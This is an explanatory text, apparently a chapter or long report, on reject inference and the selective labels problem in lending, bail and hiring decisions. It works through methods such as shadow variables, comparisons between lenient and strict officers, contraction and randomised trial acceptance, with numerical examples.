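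*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows mathematically that as a shadow variable's connection with the outcome weakens, the range of answers that the data can't rule out widens without limit. Researchers usually consider only whether this connection exists. Collecting more data helps little with computing the range, because a thousandfold increase extends the part an analyst can reliably examine by only one unit on the scale that measures how strongly acceptance depends on the outcome. An analyst may therefore report a misleadingly narrow range without any warning.

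Bücker also reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable in it, or in a second, much larger application. He argues that this was inevitable, because lenders choose the characteristics in their scores for their ability to predict repayment. If a lender uses income, income affects acceptance and can't be a shadow variable. Characteristics that the lender tested and left out often predict repayment poorly, which also rules them out. The telephone bills in the example avoid this problem only because the lender learned about them after making its decisions. Even then, the method would fail if the officers had instinctively picked up on the same carefulness that makes people pay their bills.

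### Loans from other lenders

A lender can sometimes find out how rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere by requesting their later records from a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders. The lender then uses those records to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. Crook and Banasik cite Ash and Meester (2002), who tried this on business leases. At each approval rate they examined, the predicted share of bad cases was considerably closer to the true share than when they used accepted applicants alone.

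These outcomes are real, but the other lenders chose whom to accept and may have picked the better risks. Suppose 900 of the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off got loans elsewhere and 720 of them repaid. The repayment rate among those 900 is 80%, but if nothing is assumed about the remaining 1,100, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 36% to 91%. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that some lenders can't afford credit bureau data and that the data are sometimes unavailable.

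### Constraints from outside knowledge

Sometimes nobody knows the missing outcomes of individuals, but researchers do know how common an outcome is in the whole population. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, show how a model can use this. In their model, a patient's risk depends on recorded characteristics and an unrecorded one, such as pain that only the doctor knows about. The chance of being tested depends on that risk and on other factors, such as age limits for screening:

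chance of disease = S(b·x + z)

chance of a test = S(α(b·x + z) + d·x)

S is a curve that turns any number into a probability, z is the unrecorded characteristic, and α shows how steeply testing rises with risk. The numbers in d show which characteristics affect testing among patients at the same risk.

Many combinations of these values could fit the data, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The first fixes the average risk at the known prevalence of the disease. The second sets some entries in d to zero, on the assumption that doctors mostly test according to risk. For example, height may affect a woman's risk of breast cancer, but it should affect whether she is tested only through that risk.

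Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested had a cancer diagnosis. The researchers constrained the model to an overall rate of 2%, based on national statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. Without this constraint, the model's estimates of risk first rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence. This is probably because British women aren't routinely invited for screening until they are 50, so younger women who have mammograms tend to be at unusually high risk.

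Some of the untested women attended a later follow-up, which allowed a partial check. Of the fifth the model rated at highest risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth it rated lowest. But the women who came back may have differed from those who didn't.

A lender would find this harder, because no public statistic records how often all its applicants would repay its loans. Even knowing the overall rate wouldn't reveal every policy error. Suppose the lender learned that 72% of its 10,000 applicants, or 7,200, would repay. Since 3,600 borrowers did repay, the other 3,600 must be among the 6,000 rejected applicants, which makes their repayment rate 60%. If higher scorers repay at least as often as lower scorers, the rate among the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off is at least 60% and at most 82%, the rate for those just above it.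 The break-even rate of 70% falls inside that range, so the lender still couldn't tell whether lending to those 2,000 would be profitable.

### Tests against known outcomes

Researchers can rarely tell whether reject inference worked, because the outcomes needed to check it are missing. Crook and Banasik could check it because they had data from the lender that accepted almost everyone in 1997. The data covered 12,208 applications and recorded whom the lender would normally have rejected. They fitted models to the applicants it would normally have accepted, then tested those models on a sample of all applicants.

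The lender would normally have accepted about two-thirds of these applicants, and at that rate reject inference had almost no room to improve the model. A model fitted to accepted applicants had an AUC of .7818, compared with .7837 for a model fitted to all of them. Reweighting lowered it to .7765. When Crook and Banasik simulated a lender that accepted only a fifth of applicants, the gap was wider, at .7821 against .8049, but reweighting lowered the AUC by more, to .7374. Extrapolation, which Crook and Banasik call "both useless and harmless", hardly changed how many applicants the model classified correctly.

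They also found a simpler way to improve the strict lender's results. The model fitted to accepted applicants classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, and the model fitted to everybody classified 73.7% correctly. Keeping the first model but choosing its threshold to match the true overall default rate raised its accuracy to 72.6%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. A good estimate of that rate improved accuracy more than any method that reconstructed individual outcomes.

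Other researchers have also doubted reject inference. Ehrhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, urged caution about the standard methods. The review in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* found little evidence that earlier methods improve a scorecard, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls their practical benefits questionable.

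In theory, many of these methods should produce only small gains. If outcomes are missing at random and the model has the right form, fitting it to accepted applicants already gives the right predictions, so there is no bias to remove. If outcomes are missing not at random, extrapolation, reweighting and self-learning all depend on a false assumption.

Kozodoi and colleagues carried out the most thorough recent comparison. Their data came from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected. Of these applicants, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way. The researchers used each method to train models on the ordinary data, then tested them on the random sample. The last column gives the average default rate among accepted applicants if the lender accepted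 the 20% to 40% that each model scored best.

| Method | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-learning | .8166 | 22.1% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Heckman's model, fitted in two steps | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Hard cut-off | .8033 | 24.6% |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Labels based on credit bureau scores | .7978 | 25.1% |
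| Bivariate probit | .7444 | 30.2% |
| Labelling all rejected applicants as bad | .6676 | 31.4% |

Labelling everyone as bad was by far the worst method. Parcelling and hard cut-off slightly improved the AUC but slightly raised the default rate among the applicants the lender would accept. Only the new self-learning method clearly improved both, cutting the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. The method's designers ran this comparison on data from one lender, and several of them had worked at Monedo. In their simulations, the method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, although they note that this limit depends on how many applicants are creditworthy. Heckman's model did better than self-learning when staff had overridden more than about 20% of the computer's decisions, but it did very badly when there were few overrides.

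### Why evaluation gained more than training

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success in estimating a model's performance on all applicants. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, keeps the real outcomes of accepted applicants and gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the chance of default implied by an earlier score. It calculates the AUC or another measure, draws new random outcomes, and repeats this until the average settles. When they tested models on accepted applicants alone, their AUC estimates were typically off by .1234. Bayesian evaluation reduced the error to .0111.

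The gain is larger partly because leaving out rejected applicants does more harm in testing than in training. In a simulation, testing a model only on accepted applicants predicted a default rate of 1.4%, when the true rate was about 21%. Training only on accepted applicants raised the default rate by about six percentage points. Crook and Banasik had also found that testing on accepted applicants overstated a model's performance. For their strict lender, it gave an AUC of .8654, when the true AUC was .7821.

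Evaluation can also tolerate more mistakes about individuals than training can. Assigned outcomes improve a model's ranking only if they add information the model lacks about who repays. Estimating an average often requires only including rejected applicants in the right proportion and getting their overall default rate about right, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Even when the earlier scores were badly distorted, Bayesian evaluation beat testing on accepted applicants in the simulations.

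Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training would earn a lender $2.97 more per loan and better evaluation $29.27 more. The gain from evaluation is larger because it helps the lender choose how many applicants to accept. Both figures assume an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount due on each default. The $29.27 figure looks too high, since elsewhere in the paper they put that gain at no more than 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan.

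A lender can estimate overall performance accurately and still not find its wrong rejections. In the running example, 90% of the 500 recent immigrants would repay. If the old score gave them a 40% chance of repaying, Bayesian evaluation would randomly label about 300 of them as defaulters. This might hardly affect the estimated AUC for all 10,000 applicants, but it would make rejecting the 500 look reasonable.

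The same circularity arises whenever someone uses a model fitted to accepted applicants to check past rejections. Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-BAAM*, built a scorecard from the bank statements and application forms of 611 small-business loan applicants in Malaysia, 93 of whom had a history of default. Its AUC was .806 on applicants kept out of training. The paper also analyses rejected cases. Poor scores for most rejected applicants on a scorecard like this would not show that the lender was right to reject them. There are no outcomes to check those scores against, and they may match the lender's decisions only because both treat the same characteristics as signs of risk. In the example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the retrained model would also have rejected every applicant the lender rejected, although all of them would have repaid.

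## Comparing decision-makers who disagree

A scorecard fitted to accepted applicants tends to repeat the decisions it is supposed to check. A second decision-maker who accepted different people can provide better evidence. If a lenient loan officer accepts the kind of applicants a strict colleague rejects, the lenient officer's records include outcomes that the strict officer's records lack.

### Two loan officers

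Suppose the lender in the running example employed two loan officers before it automated its decisions, and randomly assigned 1,000 applicants to each.

| | Accepted | Repaid | Defaulted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 400 | 360 | 40 | 600 |
| Lenient officer | 600 | 510 | 90 | 400 |

Random assignment means that the two groups of 1,000 should be about equally creditworthy. The lenient officer made 200 more loans than the strict one, and 150 more of her borrowers repaid. The repayment rate on the extra loans is therefore

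(510 − 360) / (600 − 400) = 150 / 200 = 75%

This is above the break-even rate of 70%, so the strict officer made a policy error by rejecting these applicants. Each repaid loan earns 3 units and each default loses 7, so the extra loans earned 450 units and lost 350. A manager who compared only the officers' overall repayment rates, 90% and 85%, would have concluded that the strict officer's policy was better.

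The 75% estimate is uncertain because the officers saw different applicants. Chance differences between the two groups affect the result, and dividing by a small difference in acceptance rates magnifies them. With 1,000 applicants per officer, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 86%, which includes the break-even rate. With 10,000 applicants per officer and the same rates, it would run from about 72% to 78%.

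Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. An instrument is something that affects whether people are accepted but has no other connection with how they turn out. Here, the instrument is which officer happened to get the file.

### How the comparison can go wrong

The comparison is valid only if the lender assigned applicants to the officers at random. If it sent existing customers to the lenient officer, her borrowers may have repaid more often because they were better risks. A reviewer can compare the incomes, debts and scores of the two officers' applicants, and a large difference would show that the assignment wasn't random. Similar averages are reassuring but don't prove random assignment, because the groups could still differ in something the lender didn't record.

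The choice of officer must also affect repayment only through whether the applicant is accepted. Suppose the lenient officer calls borrowers who miss an instalment, and this prevents 20 defaults among the 400 borrowers both officers would accept. Without the calls, she would have had 490 repayments, and the rate for the extra 200 borrowers would have been 130 / 200 = 65%, below break-even. The calls raised repayment among her 600 borrowers by only 3.3 percentage points, but the calculation attributes all 20 prevented defaults to the extra 200 borrowers.

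*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats this condition as automatically satisfied because it assumes that each person has a fixed outcome, which acceptance only reveals. This assumption is reasonable for a disease that a test detects, but less reasonable for a loan if the officer also sets its size and interest rate.

Finally, the lenient officer must accept everyone the strict one would, a condition called monotonicity. Suppose instead that she turns down 50 of the 400 applicants he would accept, and accepts 250 he would reject. The 150 extra repayments are the repayments from the 250 minus those the 50 would have made. If 20 of the 50 would have repaid, 170 of the 250 did, which is only 68%, so rejecting the 250 was sound policy. The repayment rate among the 250 could be from 64% to 80%, depending on how many of the 50 would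 have repaid.

Research on judges gives some reason to doubt the monotonicity condition. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined whether models that explain one judge's decisions also fit the decisions of others, and found that most of the judges were not consistent with one another. For example, the models that explained Judge 16's decisions didn't fit those of Judges 1 and 8. This doesn't prove that monotonicity fails, because two judges who weigh the facts identically but differ in strictness would also disagree sometimes.

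The lender can calculate the minimum number of outcome errors the strict officer made without assuming monotonicity. The lenient officer's 1,000 applicants included at least 510 creditworthy people, because that many repaid. Apart from chance differences, the strict officer's 1,000 must have included at least 510 too, but he accepted only 360 of them, so he made at least 150 outcome errors. The lender needs monotonicity only to calculate how often the disputed applicants repay, and so decide whether rejecting them was a policy error.

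### Applicants whom both officers reject

The 75% applies only to applicants the officers disagree on. Out of every 1,000 applicants, both officers would accept about 400 and both would reject about 400. The lender has no outcomes for the 400 both would reject, and they are probably worse risks than the disputed 200.

The lender can't identify the 200 individually either, because nobody knows which of the lenient officer's 600 borrowers the strict officer would have rejected. But it can describe them as a group by the same subtraction. Suppose the lenient officer lent to 40 recent immigrants, of whom 36 repaid, and the strict officer lent to 10, of whom 9 repaid. The disputed applicants then included about 30 recent immigrants, of whom 27 (90%) repaid. These numbers are too small to rely on, but with enough files a lender could find a group of good borrowers within a larger group of rejected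 applicants.

Learning about the people whom every decision-maker rejects requires another assumption. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts from a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone and is assigned cases roughly at random. The misconduct rate among the defendants she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. Real judges are stricter, so the researchers use real judges' release and misconduct rates to estimate what hers would be. This approach doesn't assume monotonicity.

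The simplest version extends a straight line through the two loan officers' results. The repayment rate fell from 90% to 85% as the acceptance rate rose from 40% to 60%. If it kept falling at that pace, it would reach 75% when the lender accepted everyone. Then 750 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, including 240 of the 400 whom both officers reject. That group's repayment rate would be 60%, so rejecting them as a group would be sound. But results from only two officers aren't enough to tell whether the line is straight. Results from an officer who accepted 90% of applicants would leave a much smaller range to estimate.

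### Contraction

A lender can also use differences between officers to test a model. Suppose it wants to know whether its scoring model would choose better borrowers than the strict officer did. It can't simply run the model on his 1,000 applicants, because the model would accept some people he rejected, whose outcomes are unknown. *The Selective Labels Problem* avoids this by starting with the most lenient decision-maker and letting the model reject more people. The method, called contraction, works as follows:

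1. Find the officer with the highest acceptance rate. Here she accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants.
2. Take those 600 borrowers, all of whom have known outcomes, and rank them by the model's prediction of risk.
3. Reject the riskiest until the acceptance rate matches the strict officer's. Here this means rejecting 200 and keeping 400.
4. Count the defaults among the 400 and divide by all 1,000 applicants the lenient officer saw.
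5. Compare the result with the strict officer's defaults as a share of his own 1,000 applicants.

Suppose 28 of the model's 400 borrowers defaulted. Its failure rate, measured over all 1,000 applicants, is 2.8%, compared with 4% for the strict officer. 372 of the model's borrowers repaid, compared with 360 of the officer's, so the model would have wrongly rejected 12 fewer creditworthy people in every 1,000 applicants. Comparing them at the same acceptance rate is important because an officer can always reduce defaults by lending less.

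Contraction uses only observed outcomes, so it requires no guessing even when officers relied on information missing from the file. But it can test a model only at acceptance rates no higher than the most lenient officer's, and only on people she accepted. A model choosing from all 1,000 applicants might pick some whom she had rejected for good reasons that she never recorded, and would then do worse than the test suggests. The estimate is more reliable if she handled many cases, rejected few people and mostly agreed with the model about which ones to reject. If every officer wrongly rejects the same group, contraction can't reveal it, because nobody in that group has an observed outcome.

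### The bail study

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier use of this idea by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who studied judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released more defendants than others. The researchers could therefore train a model on released defendants and use the differences in leniency to check its decisions against those of stricter judges.

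In one simulation, following the model's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime. In the simulation, a court could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The 41.9% figure is the one that bears on wrong rejections, because it implies that judges were jailing many people they could have released safely. It's also the harder one to establish. Contraction only adds rejections to a lenient judge's list, but jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges had jailed. Nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released, so any such figure depends on estimates.

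Kleinberg and colleagues also considered that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts. A judge may worry especially about violence or racial inequity, for example. If she jails someone who is unlikely to miss a court date but might hurt somebody, her decision will wrongly look like a mistake under a model trained only to predict missed court dates. It therefore matters that the simulated gains extended to violent crime.

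Later work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan also found errors in judges' predictions. He estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a share of judges, so it doesn't show how many defendants they wrongly jailed.

### Training a model on several decision-makers

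Chen and colleagues turn the comparison into a way of training a model, and allow for any number of decision-makers. For applicants with the same recorded file x, their formula gives

P(repays | x) = Cov(accepted × repaid, officer | x) / Cov(accepted, officer | x)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The top of the fraction measures how the number of repaid loans varies with the officer, and the bottom measures how the number of acceptances does. With two officers and one type of file, the formula reduces to (0.51 − 0.36) / (0.60 − 0.40), or 75%, as before.

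Chen and colleagues interpret the result more ambitiously, as the repayment rate for everyone with that file, including people whom all the officers would reject. Instead of monotonicity, they assume that among people with the same file, the effect of the choice of officer on acceptance is uncorrelated with the chance of repaying. If all the applicants in the example had identical files, the overall repayment rate would then be 75%, so the 400 whom both officers reject would have to repay at 60%. The straight line gave the same answer only because the two acceptance rates happen to add up to 100%. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

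Without that assumption they calculate a range, extending Manski's approach. Between 360 and 960 of the strict officer's 1,000 applicants could be creditworthy, depending on how many of the 600 he rejected are. For the lenient officer, the range is 510 to 910. Since the lender assigned the applicants at random, the true rate should lie in both ranges, so it is between 51% and 91%, which is no narrower than the lenient officer's range alone. Comparing officers narrows the range more when one is lenient towards the self-employed, for example, and another towards recent immigrants, because the lender can then calculate a separate range for each kind of applicant.

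Training can use either exact probabilities or ranges. With exact probabilities and a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm predicts the more likely outcome for each type of file and gives mistakes more weight the further that type's probability is from one half. A lender would have to measure that distance from its 70% break-even rate instead, because a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns. With only ranges, the algorithm looks for the model that does best in the worst case the data allow.

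### Treating agreement as evidence

Disagreement between officers reveals little about the applicants they all reject. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, uses agreement instead. When several experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method fills in the missing outcome as negative.

Suppose practically every loan officer rejects applicants who are in the middle of a bankruptcy. The lender has almost no borrowers like them, so reweighting its other borrowers won't help. De-Arteaga and colleagues would have the lender record these applicants as defaulters and train the model on the enlarged data. This is more careful than labelling every rejected applicant a defaulter, because it leaves the outcome missing for rejected applicants on whom officers disagree.

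De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two uses for these added labels. If the experts probably agree because they know something, a model can learn it by training on the labels. If the experts may be wrong, a tester can keep the labels out of training and use them to evaluate the model. For example, if a new model would accept 30 applicants whom every officer rejects, someone should look at those 30 files before deciding whether the model or the officers are wrong.

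Experts may agree because they share an error. Both loan officers might have learned from the same manager to distrust short credit histories. In the running example, recent immigrants with such histories make up 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and 45 of them would repay. If both officers rejected all 50, the method would record them all as defaulters. The model would then learn the officers' mistake, and reviewers would no longer see the missing outcomes that might have led them to check.

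De-Arteaga and colleagues examined this danger in a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). They simulated experts with different kinds of skill and error, including shared biases, and measured the effect on women separately. They knew every true outcome because the cases were simulated. Combining the recorded outcomes with labels based on agreement gave the best results in every case except what the paper calls the method's failure mode. A lender can't look up the true outcomes, so to find out whether it is in that situation, it would have to accept some of the people its officers all reject.

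### A medical school that reversed its own rejections

Outside pressure sometimes makes an institution accept people it had rejected. A Texas medical school admitted 50 applicants this way, and DeVaul and colleagues (1987) found that they did as well as the other students.

In this natural experiment, the school's first decision corresponds to the strict loan officer and its second to the lenient one. Monotonicity holds because the school didn't withdraw its earlier offers when it admitted the 50. An advantage over the loan example is that the school knew exactly which students it would have turned away and could follow each of them.

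The 50 were not a random sample of the applicants the school had rejected, though. Some of the strongest had presumably accepted places elsewhere by then, which would make the result more impressive. But the school may have picked the best of those who were left.

Fifty students are also too few to rule out a modest difference. If 90% of a school's ordinary students graduate, but only 85% of the applicants it rejects would have graduated, a group of 50 rejected applicants would still have a graduation rate of 90% or more about one time in five. If the true rate for rejected applicants were 80%, this would happen only about one time in twenty. The Texas result is therefore good evidence against a large gap, but much weaker evidence that there was no gap at all.

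The equal results also don't show that the school should have admitted everyone, because a school has a limited number of places and must reject some people who would do well. A lender, by contrast, can make any loan it expects to be profitable. The results suggest that the school's ranking didn't help it choose between these two groups, so it might have done as well by choosing among them at random.

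### When one company screens for many employers

All these comparisons need decision-makers who differ. If the lender replaced both officers with one model, each set of 1,000 applicants would produce about 400 loans and 360 repayments. The calculation would then be 0 / 0, and the lender would have no evidence about the 200 applicants the officers used to disagree on.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many employers use the same company to screen job applicants. The data come from one such company, pymetrics, and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

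Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to tell at least 50 current employees in the role apart from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics does not recommend those who score below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count this as a rejection, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to read the ones the software had turned down. On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. (Looking at each position separately, the researchers also found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which the combined figures had hidden.)

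Most people applied only once, but more than 500,000 applied to several positions. Among those who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection.

To see whether chance could explain these figures, Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline in which each decision is independent of the others. If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the baseline chance of rejection from all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. If every position rejected 41.8%, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. These last two figures are only a rough guide because the positions had different rejection rates. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than the study's own baseline for every number of applications.

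This is partly because pymetrics keeps each person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so models that give similar weight to the same results will reject the same people. Forty-two models were also used for positions at more than one company, although very few people applied to two employers that shared a model.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same test on the correspondence study by Kline, Rose and Walters, whose employers were unlikely to share one screening system. In that study, the independent baseline accurately predicted how often invented applicants got no callbacks. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be specific to having one company assess everyone.

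The comparison is weaker than it seems because real applicants differ in quality, and those differences alone can make rejections cluster. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing. Suppose that 10% of real applicants are weak, and that each employer, deciding independently, rejects weak applicants 91% of the time and the others 36% of the time. The overall rejection rate is then 41.5%, and 3.9% of people who apply to ten positions are rejected by all ten. This nearly matches the observed 4% without any shared software.

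Systemic rejection therefore doesn't prove that the rejections were wrong, but it isn't evidence that they were right either. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the game results predict success at work. The models learned to recognise people who resemble an employer's current employees, and data on those employees can't show how rejected applicants would have done. Ten rejections based on one set of game results are also closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If a slow internet connection spoiled an applicant's results, those results could count against her in every application for almost eleven months.

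The models' decisions did differ to some extent. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models for the researchers, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. Nobody applies for that many kinds of job, so a more realistic simulation limited applicants to positions connected to their original choices by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

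An auditor can't treat the more generous models as lenient loan officers, though. People choose where to apply, so they aren't assigned to models at random, and someone who succeeds in a sales job might still have failed in the finance job that rejected her. An auditor could instead use such data to find people who were rejected everywhere they applied, and ask the employers to read their applications.

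## Accepting some rejected applicants to observe the outcome

If every loan officer rejects the same people, comparing officers can't show how those people would have repaid. The German bank whose records Bücker reanalysed had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted had defaulted. He concluded that it was impossible to determine from the bank's data how the other 5,780 would have repaid. The bank could have learned a great deal about them by lending to a few hundred.

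Trial acceptance means accepting a random share of the applicants a system would reject, to observe their outcomes. People chosen at random, unlike those accepted through an officer's override, are typical of the group they were drawn from, even in ways nobody recorded. The lender therefore doesn't have to assume outcomes are missing at random, and it gains overlap below the cut-off, where it had none.

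### Running the trial

1. Decide who is eligible. The lender might leave out suspected fraudsters and anyone it can't legally lend to. The results will then apply only to the people who remain.
2. Fix each eligible applicant's chance of acceptance before the draw, and log it with the score and the date. Let a computer make the draw.
3. Cap the loss by fixing the number of loans. If a default costs 7 units, 300 loans can't lose more than 2,100.
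4. Make the loans on ordinary terms, and wait until the borrowers have repaid or defaulted.
5. Weight each outcome by one divided by that person's chance of acceptance.

If officers can veto people after the draw, they will remove those whose applications look worst, and the measured repayment rate will probably be too high. Staff who collect payments shouldn't know which loans belong to the trial, because they might chase those borrowers harder. The lender also shouldn't stop the trial early because defaults look alarming. If it did, unlucky trials would end sooner than lucky ones, which would make rejected applicants seem worse than they are.

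Some applicants will turn the loan down. If applicants accepted at the same rate as on the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, a lender would need to make about 2,040 offers to get 300 borrowers. It would learn only about the kind of people who accept offers, but those are the people who would affect its profits if it changed its policy.

### A random sample of everyone rejected

Suppose the lender in the running example gives each of its 6,000 rejected applicants a 5% chance and draws 300. All 300 take the loan, and 180 repay. The estimated repayment rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of

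0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 300) = 54.5% to 65.5%

Each borrower in the trial represents 20 rejected applicants, so about 3,600 of the 6,000 rejections were outcome errors. Another 3,600 creditworthy people got loans through the normal process, so the lender is rejecting about half of its creditworthy applicants. Based on the lender's records alone, that share could have been anywhere from 0 to 62.5%, and the trial narrows the range to 48–52%.

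To learn this, the lender incurs 120 defaults, which cost 840 units. The good loans earn 540, so the net loss is 300 units.

The whole interval lies below the break-even rate of 70%, so the lender was right to reject the 6,000 as a single group. But this doesn't show whether it should have accepted the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off. Only about 100 of the 300 loans would go to them. If 75 of those 100 repaid, the interval for this band would run from 66.5% to 83.5%, which includes the break-even rate.

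### Sampling by score band

The lender can instead draw 400 applicants from the 2,000 just below the cut-off. If 300 repay, the rate is again 75%, but the interval is now 70.8% to 79.2%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate, so rejecting this band was a policy error. The first trial could not have established this. The second trial also makes money, because the 300 good loans earn 900 units and the 100 defaults lose 700.

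Sampling by score band lets the lender concentrate the loans on applicants near the cut-off, where the decision is in doubt. It also costs less, since these applicants probably default less often than those with lower scores. The lender can still include a few low scorers to check how they turn out, as long as it weights the results to account for the uneven sampling.

Suppose it draws 400 of the 2,000 higher scorers, of whom 300 repay, and 100 of the 4,000 lower scorers, of whom 52 repay. In total, 352 of the 500 borrowers repay, or 70.4%, which looks like a case for accepting everyone. But each borrower in the first group represents 5 applicants and each one in the second represents 40:

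300 × 5 + 52 × 40 = 3,580 repayers among 6,000 applicants, or 59.7%

The unweighted figure is too high because the lender deliberately drew more of the better risks.

The same approach works for any group that a reviewer suspects the lender has misjudged. The 500 recent immigrants in the example are mixed in with the low scorers, so a 5% draw would include only about 25 of them. If the lender instead drew 100 of the immigrants and 90 repaid, the interval would be 84% to 96%, and the case for accepting the group would be strong.

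*Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) uses active learning, a more automated kind of targeting in which an algorithm picks the cases whose outcomes it predicts will be most useful for training. This may improve a model faster than a lottery. But to estimate how many creditworthy people it rejects, the lender must still give everyone eligible a known chance of being picked.

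### How many loans a trial needs

Four hundred loans were barely enough to put the whole interval above the 70% break-even rate. If 297 borrowers had repaid instead of 300, the interval would have started slightly below 70%. Even if the true rate is 75%, a trial of this size has only about a 60% chance of producing an interval entirely above break-even.

For an 80% chance, the number of loans needed is approximately

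n = [ (1.96 √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.7) ]²

where p is the group's true repayment rate and 0.7 is the break-even rate. The figure 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The lender doesn't know p, so it has to try several plausible values.

| True repayment rate | Loans needed | Profit from accepting all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 150 | 2,000 units |
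| 75% | about 640 | 1,000 units |
| 72% | about 4,100 | 400 units |

A small trial is therefore enough to detect a large policy error. Detecting a small error might take more loans than there are applicants in the band, but a small error also matters less to the lender's profits. The applicants have more at stake than the effect on profits suggests, because 72% of them would have repaid.

### Whether 2 to 5% is enough

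Retraining can hide how much a lender needs such a trial. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several reject inference methods over repeated cycles of lending and retraining. As the models became more accurate, their recall (here, the share of defaulters they caught) collapsed.

This can happen because defaulters are usually a minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. A model that rejects 60 of them and 100 applicants who would repay classifies 860 applicants correctly. A model that rejects only 10 of each classifies 900 correctly. Accuracy rises from 86% to 90%, while the share of defaulters rejected falls from 60% to 10%.

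*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), an earlier paper, describes such a simulation. An imaginary bank starts with a random group of customers, between 6,000 and 60,000 depending on the data and the model. The bank trains a model on them and uses it to screen a random batch of new applicants. It adds those it accepts to its customers, retrains the model, and repeats the process. The data came from Taiwan, LendingClub and the Chinese lending platform PaiPaiDai.

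The bank in that study didn't use reject inference, and its results were different. Accuracy fell slightly, while precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are right) and recall both rose. The two results should be kept separate, but both suggest that a lender can't judge whether retraining is helping from a rise in only one or two measures.

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to approve a fraction of the rejected applicants and observe whether they default. Doing this helped the models screen out defaulters, although accuracy was highest when no rejected applicants were approved. Accepting 2 to 5% was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

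The cost could be higher in practice. Everyone in these datasets had received credit from a real lender, since otherwise nobody would know whether they repaid. So even the people the imaginary bank rejected had already passed a real lender's checks. Applicants who haven't may be much worse risks, as Monedo found when it approved some at random.

A percentage of rejected applicants is also a poor way to set the size of a trial, because precision depends mainly on the number of loans. For the lender in the example, 2 to 5% means 120 to 300 loans, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points for the smaller trial and 5.5 for the larger. That is precise enough to discover that the lender rejects thousands of good borrowers, but not to decide about a particular band. A lender that rejected only 500 people would make 10 to 25 trial loans and learn very little.

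### When to stop exploring

A lender could also treat exploration as an investment and stop lending to a doubtful group when another loan is no longer worth the risk. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives when to stop for a group whose members look identical to the lender. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, where c is the break-even repayment rate. Setting c = 0.7 gives 0.3 and 0.7, which are the running example's 3 and 7 units divided by ten.

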